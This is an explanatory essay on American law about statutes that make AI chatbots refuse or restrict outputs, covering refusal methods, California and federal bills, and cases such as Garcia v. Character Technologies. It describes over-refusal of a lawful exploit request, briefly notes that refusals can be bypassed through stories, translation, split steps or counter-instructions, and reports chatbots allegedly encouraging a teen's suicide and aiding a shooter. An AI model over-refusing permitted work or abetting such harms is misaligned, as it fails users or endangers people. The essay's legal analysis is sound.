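# Legal and moral limits on laws that make AI models refuse or restrict outputs

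## What does it mean for a law to make an AI model refuse?

An AI model refuses when it declines, in whole or in part, to give an output that a user asked for. Companies build refusals into their chatbots for reasons of safety, reputation and taste, and legislatures have more recently begun to require them. In the United States alone, state lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a paper for a technology think tank in Washington. Such laws raise two worries. One is that a government that controls what a machine may write thereby controls what people may say and read. The other is that the law may be vague, costly or easy to abuse, even if nobody's rights are at stake.

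A network administrator might ask a chatbot for a short program that exploits a known flaw in her company's web server, so she can show her manager that the flaw is dangerous. A model that complies returns working code, while one that refuses returns a sentence or two declining, perhaps with an offer to explain how to repair the server. If it refuses, she loses an afternoon or tries another product. A thief targeting someone else's server could send the same request, and the model usually has only the text to judge by. The rule is meant to make the model refuse the thief, but if the model also refuses the administrator, whose request was lawful and harmless, that is an over-refusal.

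### How a company makes an output unavailable

A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every candidate and picks one, usually with some element of chance. A company can lower the probability that the model writes an exploit, but the model contains no line of code that forbids exploits and that an inspector could check. Companies commonly lower this probability in four ways.

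A developer can leave material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone may download and run. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training and measured the effect on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released version still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Skill at ordinary programming carries over to attacking programs, and no one can remove the first to get rid of the second. The timing of the cuts may also matter. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that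 the new model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text. If so, the model probably kept whatever the base had already learned about hacking. Strictly speaking, a model with gaps in its training doesn't refuse, but attempts the task and fails more often.

A second method is to train the model to decline. Developers show it many requests paired with the replies they want, or score its replies and adjust it towards the ones that score well. After enough examples in which the right answer to "write me an exploit" is a polite refusal, the model is likely to refuse such requests. But nobody chooses exactly how the model generalises from its examples. It may answer a dangerous request that is told as a story, put into another language or split into innocent-looking steps, and it may refuse the administrator's request.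 Sometimes the training has little effect. When CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

The easiest way to make a model refuse is to give it instructions at run time. The company places text that the user does not see before every conversation, such as an instruction not to discuss weapons, and can rewrite it in an afternoon. This text shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs in the same way as any other input, so a long conversation or a well-made counter-instruction can shift them back.

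Finally, the company can put a separate filter around the model, a program that reads the request, the reply or both and blocks whatever scores above some threshold. Because the filter is separate, testers can run the model without it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the closed American models in the comparison with Kimi K3 ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. Most filters are themselves statistical models, and lowering the threshold to catch more dangerous text also blocks more harmless text. A filter protects only where the company runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights can leave it out, which is one reason a company about to publish weights would work on the training data instead.

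Combining these methods makes a forbidden output less likely but not impossible. Suppose they leave a one-in-a-million chance that a conversation on a forbidden subject ends in a forbidden output. Over ten million such conversations, the company should expect about ten violations, and its chance of having none is roughly one in 22,000. These figures are invented, but any rate above zero makes violations almost certain at a large enough scale. A company could guarantee zero violations by withdrawing the product or replacing the model with a menu of fixed answers, but it cannot do so for a model that writes freely. It matters a good deal whether a law's drafters understood this.

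### A company's choice and a state's command

Moonshot's own stated reason for the cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro was that it did not want the release to push the limits of what freely available models can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) places the decision in the context of growing fear that autonomous AI will speed up hacking. A user who dislikes such a decision can switch to another model. Constantin notes that, by Moonshot's count, the open model V4.1-Flash from its rival DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the tasks on the same exploitation test.

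A mandated refusal is one that a law requires, either directly or by penalising the company when the model answers. It may look the same to users as a voluntary refusal, but every company the law covers must refuse the same thing, cannot change its mind when users complain, and risks a fine or a lawsuit if its model answers. Companies sometimes welcome such laws. According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, OpenAI supported California's newest chatbot law, which is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with the company's ChatGPT. A company's support does not make the rule a private choice, since the rule also binds companies that opposed it and users who had no say.

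Legislatures also regulate more than refusals. Some 2026 bills would have prohibited training chatbots to give "emotional support". FIRE, an American free-speech advocacy group that opposes most of these bills, describes this prohibition in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) as a direct regulation of the tone and content of replies. The wider term "output restriction" covers any rule on what a model may produce, including rules on tone, viewpoint or balance.

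### Four forms of legal mandate

The mandates can be sorted by what they order the company to do. This works better for individual provisions than for whole statutes, because a single statute often combines several kinds of mandate.

The clearest American example of a ban on a named output is a bill, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026). The bill would make it a federal offence to offer the public a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it "solicits, induces, or coerces minors to commit suicide", or to injure themselves or commit imminent violence. A parallel offence covers erotic descriptions of sexual conduct to minors. Each would carry a fine of up to $250,000. The bill was broader when introduced in October 2025, covering a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, whatever the user's age. Under that wording, it might have been an offence to offer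 a chatbot that set out the case for assisted dying to an adult.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The bill went to the full Senate's calendar on 11 May 2026 but has not become law. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that in August a Senate committee advanced more child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots, which conflict with a package the House had already passed. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Minnesota's law on "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people, is also a ban of this form.

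Some laws **require a response** in place of the dangerous answer. California's first statute on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), bars an operator from letting its chatbot engage with users unless the operator has a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notice that "refers the user to crisis service providers" when the user expresses such thoughts. The provision therefore requires both a refusal and a referral, and it applies to adults as well as children. The statute does not define "suicidal ideation" or "self-harm content". Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued.

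New York has a similar statute, in force since November 2025. According to FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target*, it requires companion chatbots to have protocols that detect expressions of self-harm and direct the user to crisis services, and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. A New York bill, S 5668, would go further and shut certain companion bots down for 24 hours after they detect such an expression, so they would refuse every request at what may be a bad time to do so.

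**A safety test before release.** California's second statute, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, includes such a test. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator to "perform and document a comprehensive risk assessment" of harm to child users before it makes a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available. The operator must then take "measures that reasonably mitigate any child safety risk" identified in the assessment, and later submit to independent audits. The testing provision leaves the company to find out what its model does and decide which refusals to add, rather than listing what the model may not say. The state Senate had passed the bill 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

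The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July. Read literally, the text ends the older statute's special duties towards known minors six months before their replacements begin. Those older duties are disclosure that the chatbot is AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material.

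**Liability after harm.** Under SB 243, anyone who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" may sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, a child who suffers actual harm may sue, or a parent may sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the legislature left enforcement of all its other new AI and privacy laws that session to public authorities. In both California statutes, the lawsuit depends on the breach of a duty that the statute spells out. New York's S 5668 would tie liability less closely to a defined duty. It would fine a provider when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply results in demonstrable harm. FIRE objects that this lets the government punish speech that is true but subjectively harmful whenever it can point to an injury.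 FIRE is partisan on this issue, but its objection fits the words it quotes. A company under such a law could be fined without ever having had a list of forbidden outputs to train against.

Liability can also arise without a chatbot statute. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI for wrongful death and negligence after her son's suicide. A federal judge declined to dismiss the suit, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

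These forms of law differ in who decides what the model refuses. Legislators decide when they ban named outputs, and a court can examine the wording they chose. Under testing duties and liability, the company decides by guessing what a regulator or jury will later think, and it has reason to guess cautiously.

The laws also differ in how they treat failures that no company can rule out. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which the governor vetoed, would have forbidden companion chatbots for children if they were "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Nearly every chatbot is foreseeably capable of nearly everything at some small rate, so on a literal reading the bill came close to banning companion chatbots for children. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures to prevent" its listed outputs, which a company can satisfy even if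 its model sometimes fails. The GUARD Act depends on the company's state of mind, which makes its treatment of rare failures less clear. A company that has tested its model and found one bad reply in a million arguably *knows* that its chatbot produces forbidden outputs. A company that never tested may know less, though a prosecutor could call the failure to test reckless.

The fourteen items listed in Adam's Law extend beyond obvious dangers. With a child user, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or eating disorders, but also from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", from claiming to be conscious, and from "using excessive praise or flattery". GovBuddy's text preserves age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. The law may also affect adults, because an operator must either determine each user's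 age or give everyone the children's version. The definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do, not on how a company markets it, and Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

Two rules on professional advice show the difference between banning a false claim about credentials and requiring a refusal. Under the GUARD Act, a chatbot "may not represent, directly or indirectly, that the chatbot is a licensed professional". A model could still read a tenant's lease and explain, correctly, that the landlord must return the deposit. The U.S. Senate's text would, however, require the chatbot to announce at the start of every conversation that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, even though it could then go on to explain the lease. Of the two, only California's Adam's Law calls for a refusal. When the user is a child,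 the operator must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat any physical, mental or behavioural condition, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device.

### The constitutional tools

American courts will judge most of these laws under the First Amendment, which provides that "Congress shall make no law … abridging the freedom of speech". Through the Fourteenth Amendment, it also binds state and local governments. It does not bind private companies, so the administrator has no constitutional complaint when a company decides for itself that its model will not write exploits. If a state orders the refusal, both she and the company may have one. An official who threatens a company until it agrees to refuse is also acting for the state.

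Courts must first decide whether free-speech principles apply at all. Legal theorists distinguish *covered* speech, to which those principles apply, from *protected* speech, which they ultimately shield from restriction. Two rival firms that agree by telephone to fix prices use only words, but courts punish them without applying a free-speech test because their agreement is not covered. A newspaper's false report about a senator is covered, so the senator must meet a demanding constitutional standard to win damages. If the paper knew the report was false, the senator can meet that standard, and the report is unprotected. Coverage matters a great deal for AI outputs because a legislature needs little more than a rational reason to regulate speech that is not covered.

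If the speech is covered, the next question is what triggers the rule. A content-based rule applies to speech because of its subject or message, and a viewpoint-based rule is a content-based rule that targets one side of a question. The default limits for children in Adam's Law, one hour per session and two hours per day, apply whatever the conversation is about, so they look content-neutral. The law's provision on diagnosis is content-based because it depends on subject matter. Its provision against *encouraging* self-harm at least resembles a viewpoint-based rule, because the chatbot remains free to discourage self-harm, though a state would reply that the provision targets inducing an act rather than expressing an opinion.

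The classification usually determines how strictly a court reviews a law. Content-based rules generally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and is using the least restrictive means of achieving it. Few laws survive this test, and viewpoint-based rules are the least likely to. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and means that do not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Thayer (2026), in *Ai Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a rule requiring every chatbot to verify ages would face intermediate scrutiny and probably survive. He relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The comparison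 is weaker than he suggests, because Texas was keeping minors from material it could already lawfully deny them, whereas most of what a chatbot writes for a fifteen-year-old is ordinary material such as homework help.

Thayer advises legislators who share his aims to avoid content-based restrictions altogether and rely on accounts, age checks, parental oversight and transparency. A law that makes a model refuse can hardly follow that advice, because it has to identify what the model must refuse, and it nearly always does so by subject or message. If AI outputs are covered speech, most such laws therefore start out facing strict scrutiny, unless the outputs fall into a category that the state may already punish, such as obscenity or true threats.

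The last tool is the distinction between facial and as-applied challenges. A facial challenge attacks a whole law or provision and aims to stop its enforcement against anyone, while an as-applied challenge attacks one use of it. The Supreme Court made facial challenges harder in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws on social media. It sent both cases back because nobody had worked through the laws' many applications and weighed the unconstitutional ones against the rest. A company that challenged the whole of Adam's Law would have to do the same analysis for fourteen kinds of output, the time limits, the audits and the advertising rules. It might do better with an as-applied challenge. For example, a chatbot might read Romeo's lines while a fifteen-year-old practises Juliet's for a school play, and a prosecutor might call this simulated romantic interest. The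 operator could well win that case, but every other provision of the statute would remain in force.

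## Is the output of an AI model protected speech in American law?

No American appeals court appears to have answered this question by early December 2026, and the best-known trial-court decision on it left it open. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a person must hold the right. They disagree about whether that person is the company that trained the model, the user who prompted it, or the same user as a reader of the reply. The choice matters because each claim covers different outputs. For example, a company that never considered whether its chatbot should explain eviction law has a weak claim to be speaking when the chatbot does so. But if a law forbids the explanation, a tenant who wanted it loses just as much, whatever the company intended.

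### The model

Under current American law, a chatbot has no rights of its own, though this is a narrower question than whether its output is protected. In a footnote to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida wrote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. She cited a 1983 appeal about a talking cat called Blackie, whose owners had objected to buying a business licence.

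Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in *Siri-ously?* (2016) that the law is less settled here than it looks. Courts often justify free speech by its value to the audience, or by the danger of letting officials act as censors, and neither reason depends on a human speaker. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, quotes their conclusion that nothing in existing law "rules out" rights for a sufficiently complex AI. He answers that the Constitution gives free-speech rights only to human beings within American jurisdiction, and to corporations on behalf of such people. Massaro and Norton's reasoning also better supports rights for the audience than for the AI, because if the value to listeners justifies the protection, the listeners can hold the right themselves.

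### The company as an editor

The company's best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited social media platforms' freedom to remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion explained how they should treat a platform's main feed. She reasoned that a platform expresses something when it ranks and removes posts under its own standards, just as a newspaper editor does when choosing among articles other people wrote. She did not address feeds that merely give users whatever their past behaviour suggests they want.

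Justice Barrett joined that opinion in full and supplied the fifth vote for applying it to the platforms, but she wrote separately about algorithms and AI. She reasoned that if a platform builds an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice. She was less sure about owners who "hand the reins" to an AI tool, telling it to remove "hateful" content and letting a language model work out what that means, because perhaps no human has then made an expressive choice. Justice Alito, writing for himself and two colleagues who agreed only with the result, raised a similar doubt. He wrote that even the engineers often cannot explain why such systems decide as they do, and he wanted the Court to consider whether those decisions are as expressive as human ones. So four justices have expressed doubt about whether an AI model's own decisions are expressive,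 which is what a chatbot company most needs the Court to accept.

Training a model is most like setting moderation rules when the company begins with a rule. Suppose managers write a policy that their chatbot will not explain how to make nerve agents, then train and filter the model until it nearly always declines. The decision to exclude the material is theirs, just as a platform's decision to remove videos of beheadings is its own. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) extend the point to what a model does say, comparing a developer who selects training data and adjusts the model with human feedback to a publisher who hires reporters and sets procedures for them. They also cite researchers who gave a model a written "constitution" to guide its replies.

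Most of what a chatbot does bears less resemblance to a platform's moderation of posts. A platform decides whether to keep a post that somebody wrote, while a model produces new text, often on a subject that nobody at the company has considered. Volokh and colleagues concede that their argument "may prove too much", since hiring and firing also shape what a company says and surely not every such decision is speech. They call the company's claim to speech protection a hard one and rest their case mainly on users' rights.

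A mandated refusal makes a company withhold something its model would have said, whereas Texas and Florida tried to make platforms carry posts they preferred to remove. Editorial freedom covers publishing as well as cutting, so the company can still claim protection, but it has to show that it chose to let the model answer. A developer can show this if it decided, after some debate, to let its model discuss assisted dying frankly with adults. It would struggle to do so if the model's frankness were only a by-product of its training data.

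Lower courts are still deciding how far the editorial argument extends, even for social media. In June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle, who is hearing the Florida case, declined to rule for either side without a trial but again treated content moderation as protected, according to Techdirt, a blog sympathetic to the platforms' free-speech claims. In August a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a hostile account, says the ruling protects blocking speech but not recommending it. If courts applied that distinction to chatbots, a company would have a stronger right to refuse than to answer, which would help it little against a law that orders it to refuse.

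### The objection that nobody is speaking

Salib denies that the company speaks through its model. He is a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and he fears that strict constitutional review would cripple laws against AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks, though his argument does not depend on that fear. He contrasts a chatbot with a video game, whose designer can use software to convey her story to players. The developers of a general chatbot want a system that can say almost anything, so nearly all its outputs will concern matters they know nothing about, and many will state opinions they would reject. For example, Salib suggests asking a model for its favourite number. Its developers would disagree with almost all of the infinitely many possible answers.

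Developers also could not easily make the model voice their own thoughts, even if they wanted to. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine a model's replies, and nobody can interpret those numbers well enough to predict the next reply. Salib therefore compares developers to parents, who shape a child but do not speak the child's sentences. He argues that incorporating does not change this, because *Citizens United* (2010) and similar cases protect a corporation's speech for the sake of the people behind it, so the corporation has no claim to protection when none of those people is speaking.

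This argument is strong for unplanned outputs but weaker for the outputs that legislatures regulate. Bills tend to concern suicide, sex and weapons, and on these subjects companies write detailed policies, train their models towards them and test the results. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said at the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that some of the things developers do in building a chatbot are expressive. She rejected both the view that everything is speech and the view that nothing is. If she is right, a court would have to ask what the company had decided about the particular output the state wants to forbid, and litigation would be slow, with engineers and policy staff as witnesses.

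Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, propose a simpler test. They argue that something counts as a person's speech only if "the speaker knows what he said when he said it". The speaker must be able to identify the words, even if he chose them badly or the audience misunderstands them. Ordinary software passes the test because it follows its programmer's rules predictably, and Austin and Levy think some traditional programs that use probabilities pass too. Machine learning fails because the system derives its own rules from examples and then makes predictions that are sometimes wrong. A platform that uses such a system to keep out hate speech will inevitably publish some, without knowing when or where. Austin and Levy conclude that the outputs are not the company's speech, because of the same uncertainty that keeps the company from promising zero forbidden outputs.

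They support the test with founding-era definitions of speech, the history of censorship and the purposes usually given for the First Amendment. They say courts never stated the test because all speech satisfied it until machine learning. If so, the history is less helpful than it looks, because no earlier court had to decide whether speech requires a speaker who knows the words.

The test is also hard to reconcile with *Moody*. The platforms in that case used algorithms to sort more posts than any staff could read, and the majority still thought their main feeds were expressive. Austin and Levy answer, correctly, that the majority confined its view to an undeveloped record. They add that evidence about how the algorithms work should change the result. Art made by chance is harder for them to address. John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4* (1951) is a score for twelve radios, which the performers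 tune to whatever happens to be on the air. Cage could not know what an audience would hear, yet a law against performing the piece would look like censorship. Austin and Levy could say that Cage knew his score and that the broadcasters knew their words. A chatbot company could say something similar about its policies, but nobody comparable to the broadcasters knew the words of its model's replies.

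Even if the test is right, it settles only whether the company is speaking. A user who reads a model's reply before publishing it knows what the words are, so the user may still be speaking.

### The user as a speaker

A woman who asks a model for a letter to the editor, changes two lines and sends it to a newspaper has made the letter her own speech, much as a senator does with a speech that an aide drafted. Cass Sunstein made this point in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2023). In a passage that Salib quotes, he argued that a law forbidding someone to create or use material made with AI regulates a person, and that it is "not relevant that AI generated the text". Salib replies that people consult a model to get something they had not already thought of, so its answer is no more their speech than a friend's answer would be.

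Salib is right about the moment when the text appears, which is also when a mandated refusal takes effect. The woman has not yet read, edited or adopted anything, so she can complain that the state took away a tool she needed in order to speak, but not that it suppressed her own words. Volokh and colleagues compare such tools to cameras. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to record police officers in public because recording makes later speech possible, even though a person holding up a phone is saying nothing. The network administrator who wants an exploit to show her manager could make the same argument.

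Salib accepts that models are useful tools for speech but says that laws on tools face a less demanding test because they burden speech only indirectly. That is often true of such laws, such as a city's limit on the volume of loudspeakers. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used because the tax singled out the press, even though ink itself expresses nothing. Courts consider why and how the state regulates a tool as well as what the tool is, and they would easily strike down a law that let a model help with speeches for a tax cut but not with speeches against it.

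This claim is weaker for the many people who use a chatbot only to learn something for themselves, such as whether a rash is serious or what a lease means. It is hard to call them speakers when they don't plan to tell anyone what they learn.

### The user as a listener

The claim that best fits those users is the right to receive information, which Volokh and colleagues consider the strongest ground for protecting AI outputs. They start from the usual reasons for free speech, which are democratic self-government, the search for truth and the competition of ideas. Voters need to hear arguments as well as make them, and a person looking for the truth can find it in a source that has no rights. Their example is a state law against AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion, gender identity or climate change. The law would deprive readers of arguments that might have changed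 their minds, whether or not anyone at the company had made an expressive choice.

Long before chatbots, the Supreme Court recognized that listeners have First Amendment rights separate from the speaker's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a scheme under which the Post Office held "communist political propaganda" sent from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The scheme was unconstitutional because it burdened the Americans to whom the mail was addressed, regardless of whether the foreign governments that produced the material had any First Amendment rights. Volokh and colleagues add that the Court has protected commercial advertising and corporate speech partly for the sake of their audiences, and that the state may not ban Machiavelli's books merely because the dead have no constitutional rights.

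Sunstein also draws on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at their universities, and the government refused to let him into the country. Mandel had no constitutional right to enter, but the Court recognised that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him. It rejected the suggestion that access to his books and recordings removed that interest altogether. Sunstein argues that the people who receive a model's output can likewise have First Amendment rights even if the model has none.

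The professors lost, though. The Court held that the government needed only a legitimate and genuine reason for keeping Mandel out, and it accepted the government's reason, that he had broken the conditions of an earlier visit. So *Mandel* helps users establish that they have a right but does little to show how strongly it protects them. The Court deferred largely because the government has exceptional power over immigration, and states have no comparable power over chatbots. *Lamont* is the better precedent for users because the addressees won, even though the Court could have deferred to the federal power over the mail.

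Lawrence Lessig has objected that speech is not always protected just because people want to hear it. He relies on a decision that upheld a ban on election spending by certain foreigners, even though American voters might have wanted to hear from them. Volokh and colleagues answer that courts have special rules for foreigners' participation in elections, and that these rules leave *Lamont* intact. According to Salib, Lessig also thinks that ordinary doctrine, applied without reflection, would probably protect AI outputs, and sees this as a reason to rethink the doctrine.

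A deeper objection is that the speech in all these cases came from people with views of their own, such as Mandel, Machiavelli and the writers of the communist pamphlets. The scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik would therefore confine the right to hear to communications that humans generated. Volokh and colleagues reply that the right rests on the communication's value to the listener, which can be present without a human author. Taken alone, that reply would protect too much, because a thermometer also gives valuable information to the person who reads it, yet a safety standard for thermometers is not censorship. The right needs some limit, and the natural one is to cover only language or images that a reader can understand as stating, arguing or depicting something. Most chatbot replies would qualify, but a stream of numbers that a model sends to a furnace would not.

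Salib's argument is consistent with this claim. He writes that the First Amendment protects the interest of rights-holders in listening to speakers who have no rights, and that AI outputs fit this description, although his title suggests that outputs fall outside the Amendment. In the previous section's terms, he accepts that outputs are covered but argues that their protection is weaker. On his view, laws that restrict listening burden speech indirectly, so they face intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard.

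Salib therefore disagrees with Volokh and colleagues mainly about how much protection listeners get. The gentler tests are for rules unrelated to suppressing speech, such as a limit on the electricity that data centres may use, even if it made chatbots slower. This is a problem for Salib, because he says that effective safety laws must control what AI systems are allowed to "say". A statute that forbids a model to argue for abortion rights works by keeping an idea from readers, and it is hard to see why the absence of a human author should make that burden indirect. His position is stronger for a nerve agent recipe, which the state would restrict because it fears what a reader will do with the instructions, not because it objects to an opinion. Volokh and colleagues, for their part, allow that courts might accept slightly more restrictions on AI speech in some settings, such as rules requiring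 disclosure.

### When the output is only a tool

Tim Wu's *Machine Speech* (2013), written when the argument was about search engines, offered another way to distinguish protected output from unprotected output. Wu observed that courts do not protect everything that conveys information, and that they tend to exclude technology that mainly carries other people's messages or performs a task for its user. He thought that many automated services were more like a telephone network than like a newspaper column or a video game, which express somebody's ideas. Treating every such service as a speaker would give its owner a constitutional defence against ordinary regulation of safety or competition.

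American courts had already drawn a similar line in accident cases. Some held the makers of faulty aeronautical charts liable, as they would the makers of a faulty compass. But in 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable after two readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. Although people had relied on false information in both kinds of work, the court thought that a pilot uses a chart as an instrument, while the encyclopedia's readers took in its ideas and decided for themselves.

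A chatbot can act as both chart and encyclopedia in one conversation. It might explain how a flaw in a web server arises, then write the program that exploits it or, if it can operate other software, run the program. Wu's distinction therefore works better for particular outputs than for whole products. Even so, some outputs fall on both sides of it. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech, because programmers read it and learn from it. But the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law targeted what the code did when someone ran it. Courts would probably treat the administrator's exploit similarly. An essay on whether governments should stockpile such exploits performs no task, so it would fall on the encyclopedia side of Wu's distinction.

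Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues against treating AI output as conduct because the legal order that results from calling it speech is clearly better than one in which the government decides what AI may say. Barthold now works for NetChoice, the trade association that brought *Moody*. This argument from consequences is most persuasive for opinions and explanations, where a "tool" label would give officials control over the material they are most tempted to censor.

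### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A lawsuit in Orlando tested these theories. Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he began using Character.AI, an app whose users talk with artificial characters, and he became attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit at the outset, arguing that the character's replies were speech that users had a right to receive, so the First Amendment barred all her claims.

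TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief supporting Garcia. It argued that the replies lacked human intent, that copyright law denies protection to works no human made, and that the court needed a fuller factual record before deciding. The copyright comparison is weak. Copyright exists to reward authors, so the lack of an author is a good reason to withhold it, but not a reason to allow censorship. Nobody holds copyright in Machiavelli's Italian text, for example, and the state still may not suppress it. The argument about the record was much closer to what the court did.

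Judge Conway ruled on 21 May 2025, at a stage when she had to take Garcia's allegations as true. She first held that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. This was a partial win for the defence, because the company could argue for its users' rights as listeners without a user joining the case.

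She then wrote that the court was "not prepared" to hold that the replies were speech "at this stage". The defendants had relied on analogies with video games and social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway answered that they had to explain *how* a chatbot resembles those media, and that they had failed to say why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She found Justice Barrett's remarks in *Moody* instructive and thought Character.AI looked more like an AI tool that makes the choices itself than like an algorithm carrying out a human choice. She also cited a recent decision in which another judge, faced with divided authority and no binding precedent, had declined to dismiss a claim so early in the case.

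Conway's use of Barrett is open to criticism because Barrett was asking when a platform speaks through its software. Conway had just allowed the company to argue on behalf of its users, and a user's interest in reading a reply does not obviously depend on whether anyone at the company made an expressive choice. Conway could respond that a right to receive speech presupposes speech, but that is the point in dispute, and she did not discuss *Lamont* or *Mandel*. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory", which is partly fair.

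Many reports presented her refusal to decide as a decision. TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected* said she had ruled that free-speech protections cannot apply to a chatbot. The headline of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) fits the footnote about the chatbot's own rights, but the motion concerned the rights of its users. Other coverage was more careful. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* drew attention to the words "at this stage", and AEI's critical commentary *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) said only that the answer "might be no".

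Conway's other main ruling also distinguished ideas from tools. She allowed claims that treat Character.AI as a defective product, but only so far as they arise from the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not its ideas or expressions. A court could accept that distinction even if it thought every reply was fully protected speech.

The case continued after her order, and the company could have raised the First Amendment again with evidence about how its model works and how much control its staff have. It had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, and the case settled in January 2026 before Conway or a higher court returned to the question. The order does not bind other judges, but lawyers suing AI companies can cite it as persuasive authority.

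### The cases still open

In *X.AI v. Ellison*, Elon Musk's AI company is challenging Minnesota's nudification law. The law bars software developers and others from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that was not in the original. The company sued in late July 2026, days before the law took effect, arguing that the law was an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, his main reasons were that the company had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm.

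On 2 October the federal appeals court in St Louis put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Judges usually consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so these judges may have thought the company's case had some force. But their order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It did not rule that AI images are speech, and citing it as if it did would repeat, in the opposite direction, the mistake reporters made about *Garcia*.

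OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her argument that free speech is no defence. The judge could rule for either side without choosing among the theories, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech that helps someone commit a crime, even when the speaker is human. The appeals court in the Minnesota case could also rule on delay or irreparable harm without deciding the status of the images.

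## If outputs are protected, which required refusals could survive in court?

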